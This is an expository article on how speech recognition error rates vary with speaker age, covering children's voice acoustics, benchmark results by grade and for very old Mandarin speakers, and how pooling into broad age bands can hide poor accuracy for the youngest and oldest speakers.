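The vocal tract is the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. Like any tube, it strengthens certain frequencies, called resonances. Speakers shift these by moving the tongue, lips and jaw. According to *Adults' Perception of Children's Vowel Production*, pitch and the two lowest resonances are the most important cues to vowels.

A short tube has higher resonances than a long one. For a plain tube that is closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, the formula is:

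F_n = (2n − 1) × c / 4L

F_n is the nth resonance, c is the speed of sound (about 350 metres per second in warm, moist air) and L is the length of the tube. A man's 17.5 cm vocal tract has its first three resonances at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A 12 cm tract, roughly the length in a child of five or six, has them at about 730, 2,190 and 3,650 Hz. In real speech, the lowest resonance of a child's vowel in "bit" is about as high as that of a man's vowel in "bet", so a system trained on adults can easily mistake the child's "bit" for "bet".

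High pitch makes a voice's resonances harder to locate. A voice has energy mainly at multiples of its pitch. A recogniser therefore has eight points below 1,000 Hz for locating a resonance when a man speaks at 120 Hz, but only three when a child speaks at 270 Hz.

*Normative study of vocal acoustic parameters from children* measured the pitch of 240 children. Average pitch was 275 Hz for boys and 257 Hz for girls aged four to five, and 222 Hz for boys and 234 Hz for girls aged ten to eleven. Boys and girls did not differ significantly at any of these ages. Adult women average about 200 Hz and men about 120 Hz, so most of the drop in boys' pitch comes after age eleven.

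Pronunciation and language develop too. *End-to-End Neural Systems for Automatic Children Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar and Narayanan, 2021) lists mispronunciations, repetitions, self-corrections and sounds that aren't words among the features that make children's speech difficult to recognize. The table gives rough ages at which each feature becomes adult-like.

| Feature | In a small child | Roughly adult-like by |
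|---|---|---|
| Resonances | Much higher than an adult's | Mid-teens |
| Pitch | Above 250 Hz | Mid-teens, after a sharp drop in boys |
| Consonants | Some missing or swapped | 5 or 6 for most, 8 or later for "r" and a few others |
| Pace and timing | Slower and less regular | About 12 |
| Grammar | Short sentences, forms like "goed" | 5 or 6 for the basics, the teens for complex sentences |
| Hesitations and restarts | Frequent | No clear age, since adults hesitate too |

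Individual children differ widely. In *Children can control the expression of masculinity and femininity through the voice*, age accounted for only 13% of the variation in girls' pitch and 21% in boys'. Feng, Xu and colleagues found that children's "r" sound was still improving in late childhood in *ChildVox* (2026), a set of tests covering sounds from newborns' cries to schoolchildren's conversation. They used two models to estimate the probability that typically developing children had pronounced "r" correctly. The estimate rose with age (a correlation of 0.57) and varied most among children aged about nine and a half to eleven.

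For school-age children, the sound of the voice seems to cause more trouble than the choice of words. Shivakumar and Narayanan added transcripts of children talking to a science tutor to the part of their system that predicts which words follow one another. On the speech of other children talking to the same tutor, that component's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected it finds a text, fell from 575 to 93, but the best WER fell only from 24.3% to 23.3%. Tay and colleagues' experiment with artificial child voices, in which identical words gave very different error rates, also suggests that the voice matters more. The science-tutor children were in grades 3 to 5, though, and grammar and vocabulary may matter more at ages three or four.

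### Reading prompts from kindergarten to grade 10

Singh and colleagues measured accuracy by grade, testing four released models on 38 hours of prompted speech from 993 children in CSLU Kids. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on recordings of adults reading audiobooks. The other two were one of the smaller Whisper models and MMS, Meta's model for more than a thousand languages. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for each.

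| Grade | Age | Whisper | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5–6 | 84.6% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 122.4% |
| 1 | 6–7 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 42.4% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 7–8 | 28.0% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 8–9 | 23.1% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 9–10 | 17.5% | 21.0% | 23.8% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 10–11 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 22.3% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 11–12 | 30.3% | 53.3% | 64.6% | 193.3% |
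| 7 | 12–13 | 26.3% | 45.8% | 56.8% | 168.3% |
| 8 | 13–14 | 22.0% | 44.1% | 55.0% | 131.5% |
| 9 | 14–15 | 23.1% | 49.2% | 56.9% | 166.6% |
| 10 | 15–16 | 22.4% | 45.5% | 55.6% | 150.9% |

Error rates fall by two-thirds or more between kindergarten and grade 5 for every model except MMS, whose rate roughly halves. The largest drop from one grade to the next is between kindergarten and grade 1.

The jump in errors at grade 6 comes from a change in the test. Children in grades 6 to 10 read mostly single words, and these models rely on surrounding words to resolve unclear sounds. Consistent with this, no model has any deletions from grade 6 onwards, as expected when a clip contains one word and the system always returns something. Sixth-graders are therefore not harder to understand than fifth-graders, and results in the table can be compared only within grades up to 5 or within grades 6 to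 10.

More than half of Whisper's 84.6% word error rate for kindergarten (47.4 points) comes from insertions, words that nobody spoke. Whisper got wrong or missed 37.2% of the words that were spoken, compared with 54.4% for Wav2Vec 2.0. It seems to recognize five-year-olds' speech better than the other models do, but it inserts far more words than HuBERT or Wav2Vec 2.0 does.

Singh and colleagues also calculated what the error rate would be if the best of the four transcripts were always chosen for each clip. It would be 42.5% in kindergarten and 14.2% in grade 4. The models often fail on different clips, but even with the best available transcripts, the error rate is about three times as high for the younger children.

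### Talking freely at the same ages

Shivakumar and Narayanan had earlier tested a range of systems on the unscripted part of CSLU Kids, in which an experimenter asked each child questions. This part contains one recording from each of 1,099 children, and the recordings average about 100 seconds. Kindergarten children had the highest error rates with every system. The rates fell steeply until grade 4 and then levelled off.

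These results show no jump at grade 6, which supports the explanation that the prompts caused the jump in the reading test. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that accuracy improves most before about age ten, at least for American English. The youngest speakers also had the most errors in *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026), a study of a reading tool for Bambara, a language of Mali.

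The choice of system affected overall accuracy more than it affected how accuracy changed with age. Among systems trained only on adults, the newer end-to-end networks were more accurate than an older hybrid recogniser, but the difference was very small by grade 10. After further training on speech from children in grades 3 to 5, the difference instead grew with age, because the hybrid system became less accurate from grade 7 onwards. It had apparently adapted too closely to the ages it was trained on.

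A system's accuracy on adults was also a poor guide to its accuracy on children. The system with the lowest error rate on adults reading audiobooks, 2.2%, had an error rate of 85.2% on the children talking freely. A system with a different design had error rates of 2.5% on the adults and 37.8% on the children. Shivakumar and Narayanan attribute this to the first system having to learn by itself how sounds align with words. Children's irregular pace and the long recordings probably disrupt that learned alignment.

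### Dividing the errors among causes

As children get older, their voices deepen, their pronunciation improves and, in CSLU Kids, the prompts change. Singh and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a causal model, a diagram of what affects what, from which they estimated the strength of each link. They sorted the possible causes into three kinds:

- physiology, represented by age and gender
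- cognition, represented by a pronunciation score
- external conditions, represented by background noise, the number of words in the clip and the difficulty of those words

They assumed that all of these directly affect errors, and that age and word difficulty also affect pronunciation. They measured a word's difficulty by how rarely it appears in six collections of text, such as news articles and film reviews. For pronunciation, a program compares the speech sound that the child should have made, p, with the sound that best matches the audio:

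score(p) = log [ P(p | audio) / max over q of P(q | audio) ]

The score is 0 if the intended sound is the best match and negative if another sound fits better. The researchers averaged the scores over each clip and sorted the clips into low, average and high groups.

The strength of a cause is its average causal effect. For a cause X with two possible values and an outcome Y, such as an error, this is:

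effect = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

The "do" means that somebody sets X to that value rather than just observing it. This matters because clips with few words, for example, may also differ from longer clips in other ways. The table shows the effects on substitutions, the most common errors. A negative number means that substitutions fall as the factor increases.

| Factor | Whisper | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 | MMS |
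|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the clip | −5.10 | −7.96 | −9.20 | −12.54 |
| Age | −3.25 | −4.10 | −4.36 | −3.60 |
| Pronunciation score | −1.25 | −1.51 | −1.07 | −1.51 |
| Clearer speech over background noise | −1.21 | −0.99 | −1.08 | −2.19 |
| Gender | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The number of words has the largest effect in all four models, followed by age. These two factors also have the largest effects on insertions in every model except MMS, and no factor has much effect on deletions. A second measure, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave a similar ranking. It also suggested that word difficulty affects pronunciation more than the child's age does.

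The finding about clip length is persuasive because it agrees with the jump at grade 6. The division between physiology and cognition is much less convincing. The study has no measurements of the children's pitch or vocal tracts, so "physiology" is essentially their age, and would include anything else that improves with age and isn't in the diagram, such as steadier timing or fewer hesitations. The pronunciation score, in turn, could partly reflect physiology. If the program that calculates it learned mainly from adults, a child with perfect pronunciation could get a low score just for having a high voice.

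The diagram also has no link between age and the number of words, even though the corpus makers gave older children shorter prompts. Unless the estimates fully correct for this, they probably understate the benefit of being older, because the older children had the harder test. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of variables and links is partly subjective and that their results come from one English corpus.

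They repeated the analysis after training two of the models further on MyST, the science-tutor corpus. The effect of age on substitutions halved for Wav2Vec 2.0, to −2.12, but barely changed for Whisper, at −3.00. These results are hard to trust because the paper's error rates conflict. Whisper's overall WER fell slightly after the extra training, from 26.3% to 25.2%, but its error rate rose in every grade except kindergarten.

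### Differences among children and between children and adults

Recognition accuracy can differ more between a five-year-old and an older child than between an average child and an adult. No adults read the CSLU Kids prompts, so the gap between the average child and adults can't be measured directly. It would be at most the average child's error rate, which is the gap if the system made no errors on adults. The table uses the six grades from kindergarten to grade 5, which had comparable prompts.

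| System | Kindergarten minus grade 5 | Largest possible gap between the average child and an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 65.9 points | 34.9 points |
| HuBERT | 50.8 points | 36.7 points |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 44.5 points | 37.0 points |
| MMS | 65.1 points | 80.3 points |

For three of the four systems, the difference among the children is larger than the largest possible gap between the average child and an adult. Whisper's result depends partly on words it invented. Without these insertions, the two figures are about equal, at 21.3 and 22.6 points.

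Comparing five-year-olds with 15-year-olds is less reliable because of the single-word prompts. Whisper's error rate is 62 points higher in kindergarten than in grade 10, though its average across all eleven grades is only 30.3%. For Wav2Vec 2.0, which performs poorly on single words, the difference is just 11 points. It would probably be larger for both models if the prompts matched.

Whisper's error rate in kindergarten is nearly four times its rate in grade 10. Its average over all grades is about seven times 4.1%, the average for the seven systems in Tay and colleagues' study on adults reading English sentences. Error rates for older children are much closer to adult rates than those for five-year-olds are, but systems may still make several times as many errors on older children as on adults.

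### Children under five

Recordings made at home give the widest range of results. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) contains video from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged six months to five years. In *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*, Li, Lavechin and colleagues (2025) report word error rates on the home recordings of 21% to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest, and 30% to 37% for adults in the same homes.

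The best-recognised children had lower error rates than the adults, probably because the children wore the microphone while the adults were often across the room. The range is also based on few families. Even the later, larger release of *The BabyView dataset* covers only 31, so one talkative or unusually clear child could noticeably change the figure for an age.

Whisper's error rates in preschool classrooms are far below the 84.6% it had for older children in CSLU Kids. Li and colleagues cite a WER of 18% for children aged three to five in the BabyView classroom recordings, compared with 12% for adults. Another study found 15.0% for children and 14.7% for adults, but it included only four children. One likely reason for the lower error rates is that a separate program first found the stretches of speech, leaving less silence in which Whisper could invent words. An earlier study of preschool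 classrooms, which used older types of recogniser, found a WER of 57.8%.

Noise could account for much of the difference between homes and classrooms. On two hours of home recordings of babies and their families, one system had a WER of 17% when the speech was much louder than the background and 62% when it was quieter. When children are recorded playing with noisy toys at home, the error rate depends on the noise of the toys as well as the children's voices.

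The youngest children say few recognisable words, so researchers often measure errors in individual speech sounds instead. Li and colleagues describe a model trained first on speech from adults, then from children of eight to ten, and finally from toddlers. It still had an error rate of 60% on the sounds made by two toddlers. Feng, Xu and colleagues tested models on English-speaking children from five months to eight years old, and the best also had an error rate of 60%. These rates can't be compared with word error rates. *ChildVox* also has no word error rates by age, so it can't show when during those years recognition starts to work.

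### The effect of the task

In many comparisons of children with adults, the two groups also do different tasks. Alkadri, Desouki and Al Jallad (2025), in *Arabic Little STT*, recorded 288 Syrian children aged 6 to 13 talking in computing classes. Whisper Large V2 had a word error rate of 82% on the children's speech, against 16% on adults reading Arabic sentences. The children were speaking a dialect in a noisy classroom, so their age can explain only part of the difference.

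Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, provide a fairer comparison, because the children and adults were talking to each other in the same recordings. One set contains children aged three to five playing with adults. The other contains clinical interviews with children aged 3 to 13. The researchers trained Whisper further on recordings of each kind, and counted a word as wrong if the system attributed it to the wrong speaker. With the large model, the error rates were:

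| Recordings | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Play, ages 3–5 | 48.4% | 19.8% |
| Clinical interviews, ages 3–13 | 35.0% | 8.4% |

The gap between children's and adults' error rates is 28.6 points in the first set and 26.6 in the second. Wrong speaker labels added only one or two points to the average error rates, so most of the gap comes from misrecognized words. The adults may have spoken more clearly than usual because they were talking to children, but the room, equipment and conversation were the same for both groups.

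Recording length also affects accuracy. Error rates are higher on very short clips, such as the single words in CSLU Kids, and can also rise on very long ones. In Shivakumar and Narayanan's tests on the science-tutor recordings, end-to-end systems got worse on turns of more than about 60 or 100 words, depending on the design. Younger children tend to give shorter answers, so in a test that doesn't control for length, some of the effect of length will look like an effect of age.

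### Autism and other developmental conditions

Xu and colleagues also divided the clinical interviews by the children's age and by the severity of their autism-related behaviour, rated on a standard scale of 1 to 10. The error rates below are for the large Whisper model.

| Severity | Aged 8 and under | Over 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–3) | 33.3% (40 sessions) | 32.8% (68 sessions) |
| High (6–10) | 42.0% (22 sessions) | 38.8% (20 sessions) |

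Error rates are 6 to 9 points higher at high severity, while the difference by age is half a point in one row and about three points in the other. With the small Whisper model, age makes almost no difference in either row.

This is compatible with the steep improvement in CSLU Kids. The interviews are designed for children who speak fluently, so they leave out many of the youngest children, whose speech is hardest to recognise. Each side of the split at age eight also combines children of very different ages. Few of the children with low scores were typical speakers, since most of those without an autism diagnosis had another condition, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or a language disorder.

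A group's error rate can therefore depend on how many of its children have such conditions. After fine-tuning, the best model in *ChildVox* had a WER of 14.8% on the science-tutor conversations and 40.2% on a version of these clinical interviews. The children were similar in age, about 8 to 10 in the first set and 8.5 on average in the second. The 25-point difference probably comes from the children's conditions, the style of conversation and the much smaller amount of interview speech available for training.

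## What does a broad age band hide?

A group's error rate depends on its members' ages as well as their developmental conditions. A single error rate for an age band is an average weighted towards the ages with the most speech. If most of the speech comes from people in their early seventies, the rate for "70 and over" can be close to the rate for 72-year-olds and far from the rate for 92-year-olds.

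### How a band's error rate is calculated

Suppose a band contains speech from n ages. Age a has a share s_a of the words in the band and an error rate r_a. Adding up all the errors and dividing by all the words gives the pooled error rate:

Pooled rate = s_1 × r_1 + s_2 × r_2 + … + s_n × r_n

If the error rate at one age rises by 20 percentage points, the pooled rate rises by 20 points multiplied by that age's share of the band's data. If that share is 1%, the pooled rate rises by 0.2 points, which few people would notice.

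Averaging over speakers instead of words doesn't remove the problem, because each age group is then weighted by its share of the speakers. In Common Voice English, a band of "60 and over" would get about 85% of its weight from people in their sixties if every clip counted equally, and 68% if every speaker did. People in their eighties and nineties would get 2% of the weight by clips and 5% by speakers.

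### Mandarin speakers aged 70 to 95

In *WildElder*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) published the figures needed for a real example. They searched online video platforms for phrases such as "80 years old" and "nursing home", and for channels run by older people. From 71 hours of video they kept 33.7 hours of Mandarin speech, after removing younger speakers, overlapping voices, loud music and badly distorted sound. Annotators transcribed the speech by hand, including repetitions and stuttering, and sorted the speakers into five-year age bands.

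The researchers split the recordings by speaker, so nobody appears in both the training and test sets. The most accurate recogniser was Conformer-WenetSpeech, which had already been trained on a large collection of Mandarin. Fine-tuning on WildElder lowered its character error rate (CER) from 16.43% to 13.54%. The table breaks down the 13.54% by age. The last column is each band's share of the characters multiplied by its error rate, as in the formula.

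| Age | Sentences | Characters | Share of characters | CER | Contribution to pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 33,715 | 67.2% | 12.85% | 8.64 points |
| 75–80 | 383 | 6,288 | 12.5% | 16.17% | 2.03 points |
| 80–85 | 380 | 8,264 | 16.5% | 12.77% | 2.10 points |
| 85–90 | 130 | 1,615 | 3.2% | 20.06% | 0.65 points |
| 90–95 | 30 | 254 | 0.5% | 24.41% | 0.12 points |
| All | 2,400 | 50,136 | 100% | 13.54% | 13.54 points |

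People aged 70 to 75 supplied two-thirds of the characters, so the pooled error rate is within a percentage point of theirs, but it is 11 points below the rate for people over 90. Even if the system had got every character wrong for the over-90s, the pooled rate would have risen only to 13.9%.

The plain mean of the five error rates is 17.25%. It is higher because it gives the 254 characters from the oldest speakers the same weight as the 33,715 from the youngest. Neither average is the error rate for older Mandarin speakers in general, because calculating that would require weighting each age by how much its members use speech recognition.

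### How far the WildElder figures can be trusted

The rates for speakers above 85 are based on 160 sentences, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many people spoke them. The average video in the corpus supplied 38 sentences, so about four videos would provide 160, and the 30 sentences from people over 90 could all come from one person. Herron and colleagues calculated that each group needs about 35 speakers, so this sample is far too small to give a reliable rate for the age group.

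The error rate also doesn't rise steadily with age. It is lower at 80 to 85 than at 75 to 80, which ageing alone can't explain. Sentence length fits the pattern better, because the bands with shorter sentences have higher error rates. The average test sentence has 23 characters at 70 to 75, 16 at 75 to 80, 22 at 80 to 85, 12 at 85 to 90 and 8 at 90 to 95. Some of the apparent effect of age may therefore be an effect of length, as with WildASR's very short Chinese clips. The two effects are hard to separate, since very old people may have less breath and so speak in shorter phrases.

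The error rate was 10.44% for women and 16.89% for men, and the results don't show how many men are in each age band. Different proportions of men could also account for the differences between bands up to 85, but are less likely to account for the rates above 85, which are higher than the average for men.

Wang and colleagues' annotators estimated speakers' ages from titles, on-screen text, what the speakers said about themselves, and how they looked and sounded. Estimates from the voice alone are often wrong. *MedVoiceBias* (2025), a study of how audio models respond to different voices in medical decisions, checked 200 Common Voice profiles and found that the age listeners perceived disagreed with the stated age in 18% of cases. Wang and colleagues' annotators had more than the voice to judge from, but they probably still put some people in the wrong band. Random mistakes would make the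 bands look more alike than they are. The bands also share their end points, so a 75-year-old could belong to either of two.

Wang and colleagues give an insertion rate of 12.38% for people aged 85 to 90, which is probably a misprint. With that figure, the three types of error add up to 31.2%, not the total error rate of 20.06%. An insertion rate of 1.24% would give 20.06%, which is also the total needed to produce the pooled rate of 13.54%.

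These problems weaken the evidence that recognition gets worse after 85, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same whatever caused the differences between the bands.

### A high error rate can disappear in the average

In *Can Layer-wise SSL Features Improve Zero-Shot ASR Performance for Children's Speech?*, Sinha, Kathania and colleagues (2025) tested Wav2Vec 2.0 on 60 British children aged 4 to 13 reading aloud. The overall word error rate (WER) was 10.65%, but it was 27.35% at ages 4 to 6, 8.39% at 7 to 9 and 7.09% at 10 to 13. The overall rate hides how much worse the system did with the youngest children, for whom it got more than one word in four wrong.

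Sinha and colleagues don't report how many words each age group read, but working backwards from the formula gives an estimate. To produce the average of 10.65%, the youngest children would need to have read 12% of the words if all the others were aged 7 to 9, or 18% if all the others were 10 to 13. The team also built a more accurate recogniser from one of Wav2Vec 2.0's internal layers, with error rates of 13.51%, 3.75% and 4.09% for the three groups and 5.15% overall. These results narrow the youngest group's share to between 12% and 14%. So the first recogniser had an error rate of 27% on roughly an eighth of the words, but its average was still close to its rates for older children.

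A pooled rate can also improve while recognition gets worse for part of the band. No published test of children gives the word counts needed to show this, so the figures below are invented. They describe an "under 19" band before and after a recogniser update.

| Age | Words | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 8,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 17–18 | 90,000 | 5% | 4% |
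| Whole band | 100,000 | 6.1% | 5.6% |

A developer could truthfully announce that its system now makes fewer errors on people under 19, even if it gets 50% more words wrong for six-year-olds than it did before.

Something similar happens with accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on English recordings from speakers with many different accents. The error rate on a minority accent sometimes rose sharply from one system to a later one, in one case by 65 percentage points. Increases on mainstream American English were much smaller.

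Such a change would barely move the average for a whole corpus. Metzger and colleagues note that speakers with non-native accents account for only 29 of the roughly 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a corpus of European Parliament speech. By the pooling formula, a 65-point rise confined to those 29 hours would raise the corpus average by about one point. Children under seven and people over 85 usually account for an even smaller share of the speech in a general corpus.

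### Moving the boundary can change the finding

Researchers often split speakers into a younger and an older group, and the result depends on the dividing age. The table shows the result for the WildElder speakers at each of the four possible dividing ages.

| Boundary | CER below it | CER above it | Characters above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 12.9% | 15.0% | 16,421 |
| 80 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 10,133 |
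| 85 | 13.3% | 20.7% | 1,869 |
| 90 | 13.5% | 24.4% | 254 |

Moving the boundary from 80 to 85 widens the gap from less than one point to more than seven, although the recordings, transcripts and errors are the same. A reader who saw only the split at 80 would conclude that age hardly matters after 70. The gap at 80 is small because people aged 80 to 85, whom the system recognises well, supply four-fifths of the characters above that boundary.

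The boundary with the largest gap isn't necessarily the best one. The cut at 90 leaves only 30 sentences on the older side, so that result could easily be due to chance. Trying all four boundaries and reporting only the most striking result would mislead readers about as much as reporting only the cut at 80.

Sinha and colleagues' results for children change in the same way. With a split at age seven, the error rate is 27.35% for the younger group and about 8% for the older one, a gap of 19 or 20 points. With a split at age ten, the rate is between 10.7% and 12.5% for the 4-to-9-year-olds, based on estimated word shares, and 7.09% for the older children, a gap of only about four or five points.

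The WildElder results could be recalculated because Wang and colleagues published the number of characters as well as the error rate for each age band. Combining the bands correctly requires both. A plain average of the error rates for the three bands above 80, for example, gives 19.1% instead of 14.2%.

### A missing age can look covered

A label such as "under 19", which is how Common Voice defines "teens", seems to cover six-year-olds as well as 18-year-olds, but the corpus may contain no six-year-olds. If it contains none, the band's error rate doesn't show how well a system recognises them. Singh and colleagues found far more errors on six-year-olds than on ten-year-olds.

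Dembele, Diarra and colleagues (2026), in *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara*, report that their best recogniser had a word error rate of 22% overall and 29% for children under 10. They recorded readers aged 9 to 18, so "under 10" probably means nine-year-olds. The test set has 11 children, and the under-10s supplied 93 of its 620 sentences, so the group is probably one or two children. A school that applied the 29% figure to its seven-year-olds would very likely underestimate their error rate.

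Wake-word detection provides a clearer case. A wake word is the phrase that activates a voice assistant, so detecting one is a much simpler task than transcribing speech. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, tested ways to make a Spanish detector work equally well for everyone. Their age labels run from "0–20" to "51+", which seems to cover every age. These are the speakers in the test set:

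| Age band | Speakers | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 11 | 135 |
| 31–40 | 11 | 138 |
| 41–50 | 24 | 295 |
| 51+ | 1 | 7 |

López and colleagues reasonably left out groups with fewer than 20 recordings, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. But in their abstract they report that one technique reduced the disparity "for age" by 83.65%, without mentioning that the figure covers only people aged 21 to 50. They also call the 41-to-50 group older adults.

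Their scores by age don't support the 83.65% figure either. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real wake phrases the system catches. The gap between the best and worst age groups fell from 0.0129 to 0.0052, a reduction of about 60%. Most of that came from the youngest group's score falling from 0.9956 to 0.9880, while the 41-to-50 group's rose only from 0.9827 to 0.9847. These differences are all small, and none shows how well the detector works for a child or a 70-year-old.

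Narrower labels make this kind of omission easier to see. *FairSSD* (2024), a study of bias in software that detects synthetic speech, used real speech from Common Voice but excluded speakers in their seventies, eighties and nineties because there were too few samples. It compared people in their twenties, thirties and sixties. Common Voice labels ages by decade, so readers can tell that the results stop at 69. If the corpus had used a single label for everyone aged 60 and over, that group would probably have had enough samples to be included, and the test would have seemed to cover 90-year-olds.

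Researchers sometimes create such broad labels themselves. Olijslager, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) merged Common Voice's decades into "Young", "Adult" and "Senior" for *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, a study of how much software that recognises voices also reveals about speakers. They argue that listeners often can't tell a speaker in their thirties from one in their forties. That is a good reason to merge those two decades, but not to group people in their sixties with people in their nineties, as the "Senior" label presumably does.

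### Studies with different bands can't be compared

Studies of children often divide the same range of ages into different bands. Sinha and colleagues used one set of bands for the British children and another for CMU Kids, a corpus of American children. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* uses a third set.

| Test | Youngest band | Next band | Oldest band |
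|---|---|---|---|
| British children (Sinha and colleagues) | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–13 |
| CMU Kids (Sinha and colleagues) | 6–8 | – | 9–11 |
| *Benchmarking Training Paradigms* | 4–7 | 8–10 | 11–15 |

A seven-year-old is in the middle band of the first test and the youngest band of the other two. A ten-year-old is in the oldest band of the first two tests and the middle band of the third. None of the bands match, so readers can't compare the error rates by age, even where two studies used the same system.

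The difference affects when recognition seems to improve. For the British children, the large improvement comes around age seven. In *Benchmarking Training Paradigms*, it seems to come around eleven. A model trained from scratch on children's speech had a word error rate of 10.5% at ages 4 to 7, 10.4% at 8 to 10 and 2.8% at 11 to 15. Children probably don't develop so differently in the two countries.

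Part of the explanation is that the bands contain different kinds of recordings. In the benchmark, the 8-to-10 band includes the science-tutor conversations, which are harder to transcribe than read speech and contain no children of other ages. The oldest children mostly come from CSLU Kids, whose prompts for these grades are mainly single words. A model trained on similar prompts may transcribe these easily. Whisper, tested without fine-tuning, did worse on the 11-to-15 band than on the 8-to-10 band. The same age bands therefore show opposite trends for different systems, and neither trend is simply an effect of age.

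The problem is at least as serious for older people, because the age at which speakers count as old varies between studies. The "older adults" in WildASR, Tay and colleagues' benchmark, start at 50 in English, whereas everyone in WildElder is at least 70. Averaging their results, or using separate studies to claim that one system handles "older speakers" better than another, would mix people who differ in age by decades.

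### What a label can and cannot change

A broad age band can give people misleading accuracy figures, and they rely partly on such figures to decide what to test, whom to record and which errors to fix. Any harm comes from those decisions, because the band itself doesn't change how accurately a system recognises a speaker. If a recogniser gets four in ten of a six-year-old's words wrong, it does so whether the researcher files the recording under "6", "4–7" or "under 19".

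There is good evidence that the age groups with the least recorded speech are the most likely to drop out of test results, so readers get no sign that a system might fail those groups. López and colleagues' results don't include anyone over 50, and *FairSSD* leaves out the ages for which Common Voice has the fewest clips.

Some evidence suggests that separate figures by age influence plans for new recordings. After finding that most of the remaining errors came from children under 10, Dembele and colleagues called for more recordings of younger readers. Wang and colleagues made a similar recommendation for people over 85. But these are only recommendations, and the second is based on 160 sentences. Dembele and colleagues had also tried their reading app in ten classroom trials and judged it suitable for continued use in nine, but every child who took part was 10 or older.

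There is little evidence that better measurement leads developers to fix the errors. None of these studies reports a separate result for one age group and then shows a later version of the same system serving that group better. The closest evidence is about accents, and it is discouraging. Researchers had documented accent gaps for years, yet Metzger and colleagues found that the gap between standard English accents and the worst-recognised accent narrowed significantly over time in only two of eight sets of recordings. In one of those two, the gap had been widening again, and for the newest system it was 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

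Metzger and colleagues attribute this to developers rarely testing for accents themselves. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the technical reports on these systems considered accent diversity at all, so a new version could get much worse for some speakers without failing any of its developers' usual tests. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show that more testing would have prevented the increases in errors. Meta's MMS, for example, had several of the largest increases and its developers ran no accent tests, but they were also trying to cover more than a thousand languages, which may have made it less accurate in English.

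If the explanation is right, a separate error rate for young children or very old people would help most as a routine check on every new version, because a finding in a research paper can easily go unused. It would also make it easier to test the indirect link that Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues suggest between coarse age groups and missing voices. Researchers could compare corpora that report narrow age bands with corpora that don't, and see whether those with narrow bands gain more speech from the ages they lack.

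## How narrow should age bands be?

Age bands should be narrow where recognition accuracy changes quickly with age, in childhood and probably from about 75 onwards. Between those ages, narrow bands can be misleading because each one contains fewer speakers and is more likely to differ from its neighbours in something other than age.

### The case for merging middle-aged bands

Herron and colleagues argue that researchers gain nothing by comparing groups of middle-aged adults. Voices change little in middle age, they write, so there is no obvious reason for a recogniser to work better for speakers aged 35 than for those aged 50. If it seems to, the two groups probably differ in some other way, such as accent or ethnicity. Herron and colleagues therefore suggest using middle-aged bands to check a dataset, because a clear gap in accuracy between two of them is a sign that the dataset is unbalanced.

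If age bands differ in their ethnic makeup, their error rates can differ even when age has no effect. On Fair-Speech, Meta's corpus of voice commands, Veliche and colleagues found that the small Whisper model had a word error rate of 17% for Black speakers and between 4.5% and 8% for every other ethnic group. Suppose that Black speakers supply 45% of the words in one age band and 15% in another (these shares are invented), and that everyone else has an error rate of 5%. If each group's error rate is the same at every age, the rate is 10.4% for the first band and 6.8% for the second.

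Narrow age bands are more likely to differ by chance in their mix of accents, genders and incomes. If researchers split 600 speakers into two bands, both will usually have a similar mix, but with 20 bands of 30, some will probably have an unusual one.

A simulation in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* shows how an uneven mix of recordings can distort a comparison between groups. The system recognises the two groups equally well, except that some recordings have a feature that raises errors by about 11%. When 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's had the feature, the usual comparison found a significant difference between the groups in 83.3% of runs, whereas a valid test would do so in about 5%. Including the feature in the statistical model reduced the rate to 5.1%.

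### The test on Fair-Speech

The 593 speakers in Fair-Speech recorded commands on their phones in response to prompts, such as one asking how they would search for a song. Meta's *Fair-speech dataset for assistant domains* describes the commands as "unscripted", so different age bands may have used different words, which could help explain any gap in recognition accuracy between them. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* instead treats the commands as the same sentences read aloud by everyone, which would rule out that explanation.

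Veliche and colleagues tested four systems, two of them Meta's own. Meta's systems were trained on audio from videos, one on 29,800 hours transcribed by people and the other on over two million hours transcribed mostly by software. The last four columns give word error rates.

| Age | Speakers | Smaller video model | Larger video model | Whisper Small | Whisper Large V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
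| 18–22 | 84 | 6.5% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| 23–30 | 95 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| 31–45 | 285 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 46–65 | 129 | 6.9% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 3.7% |

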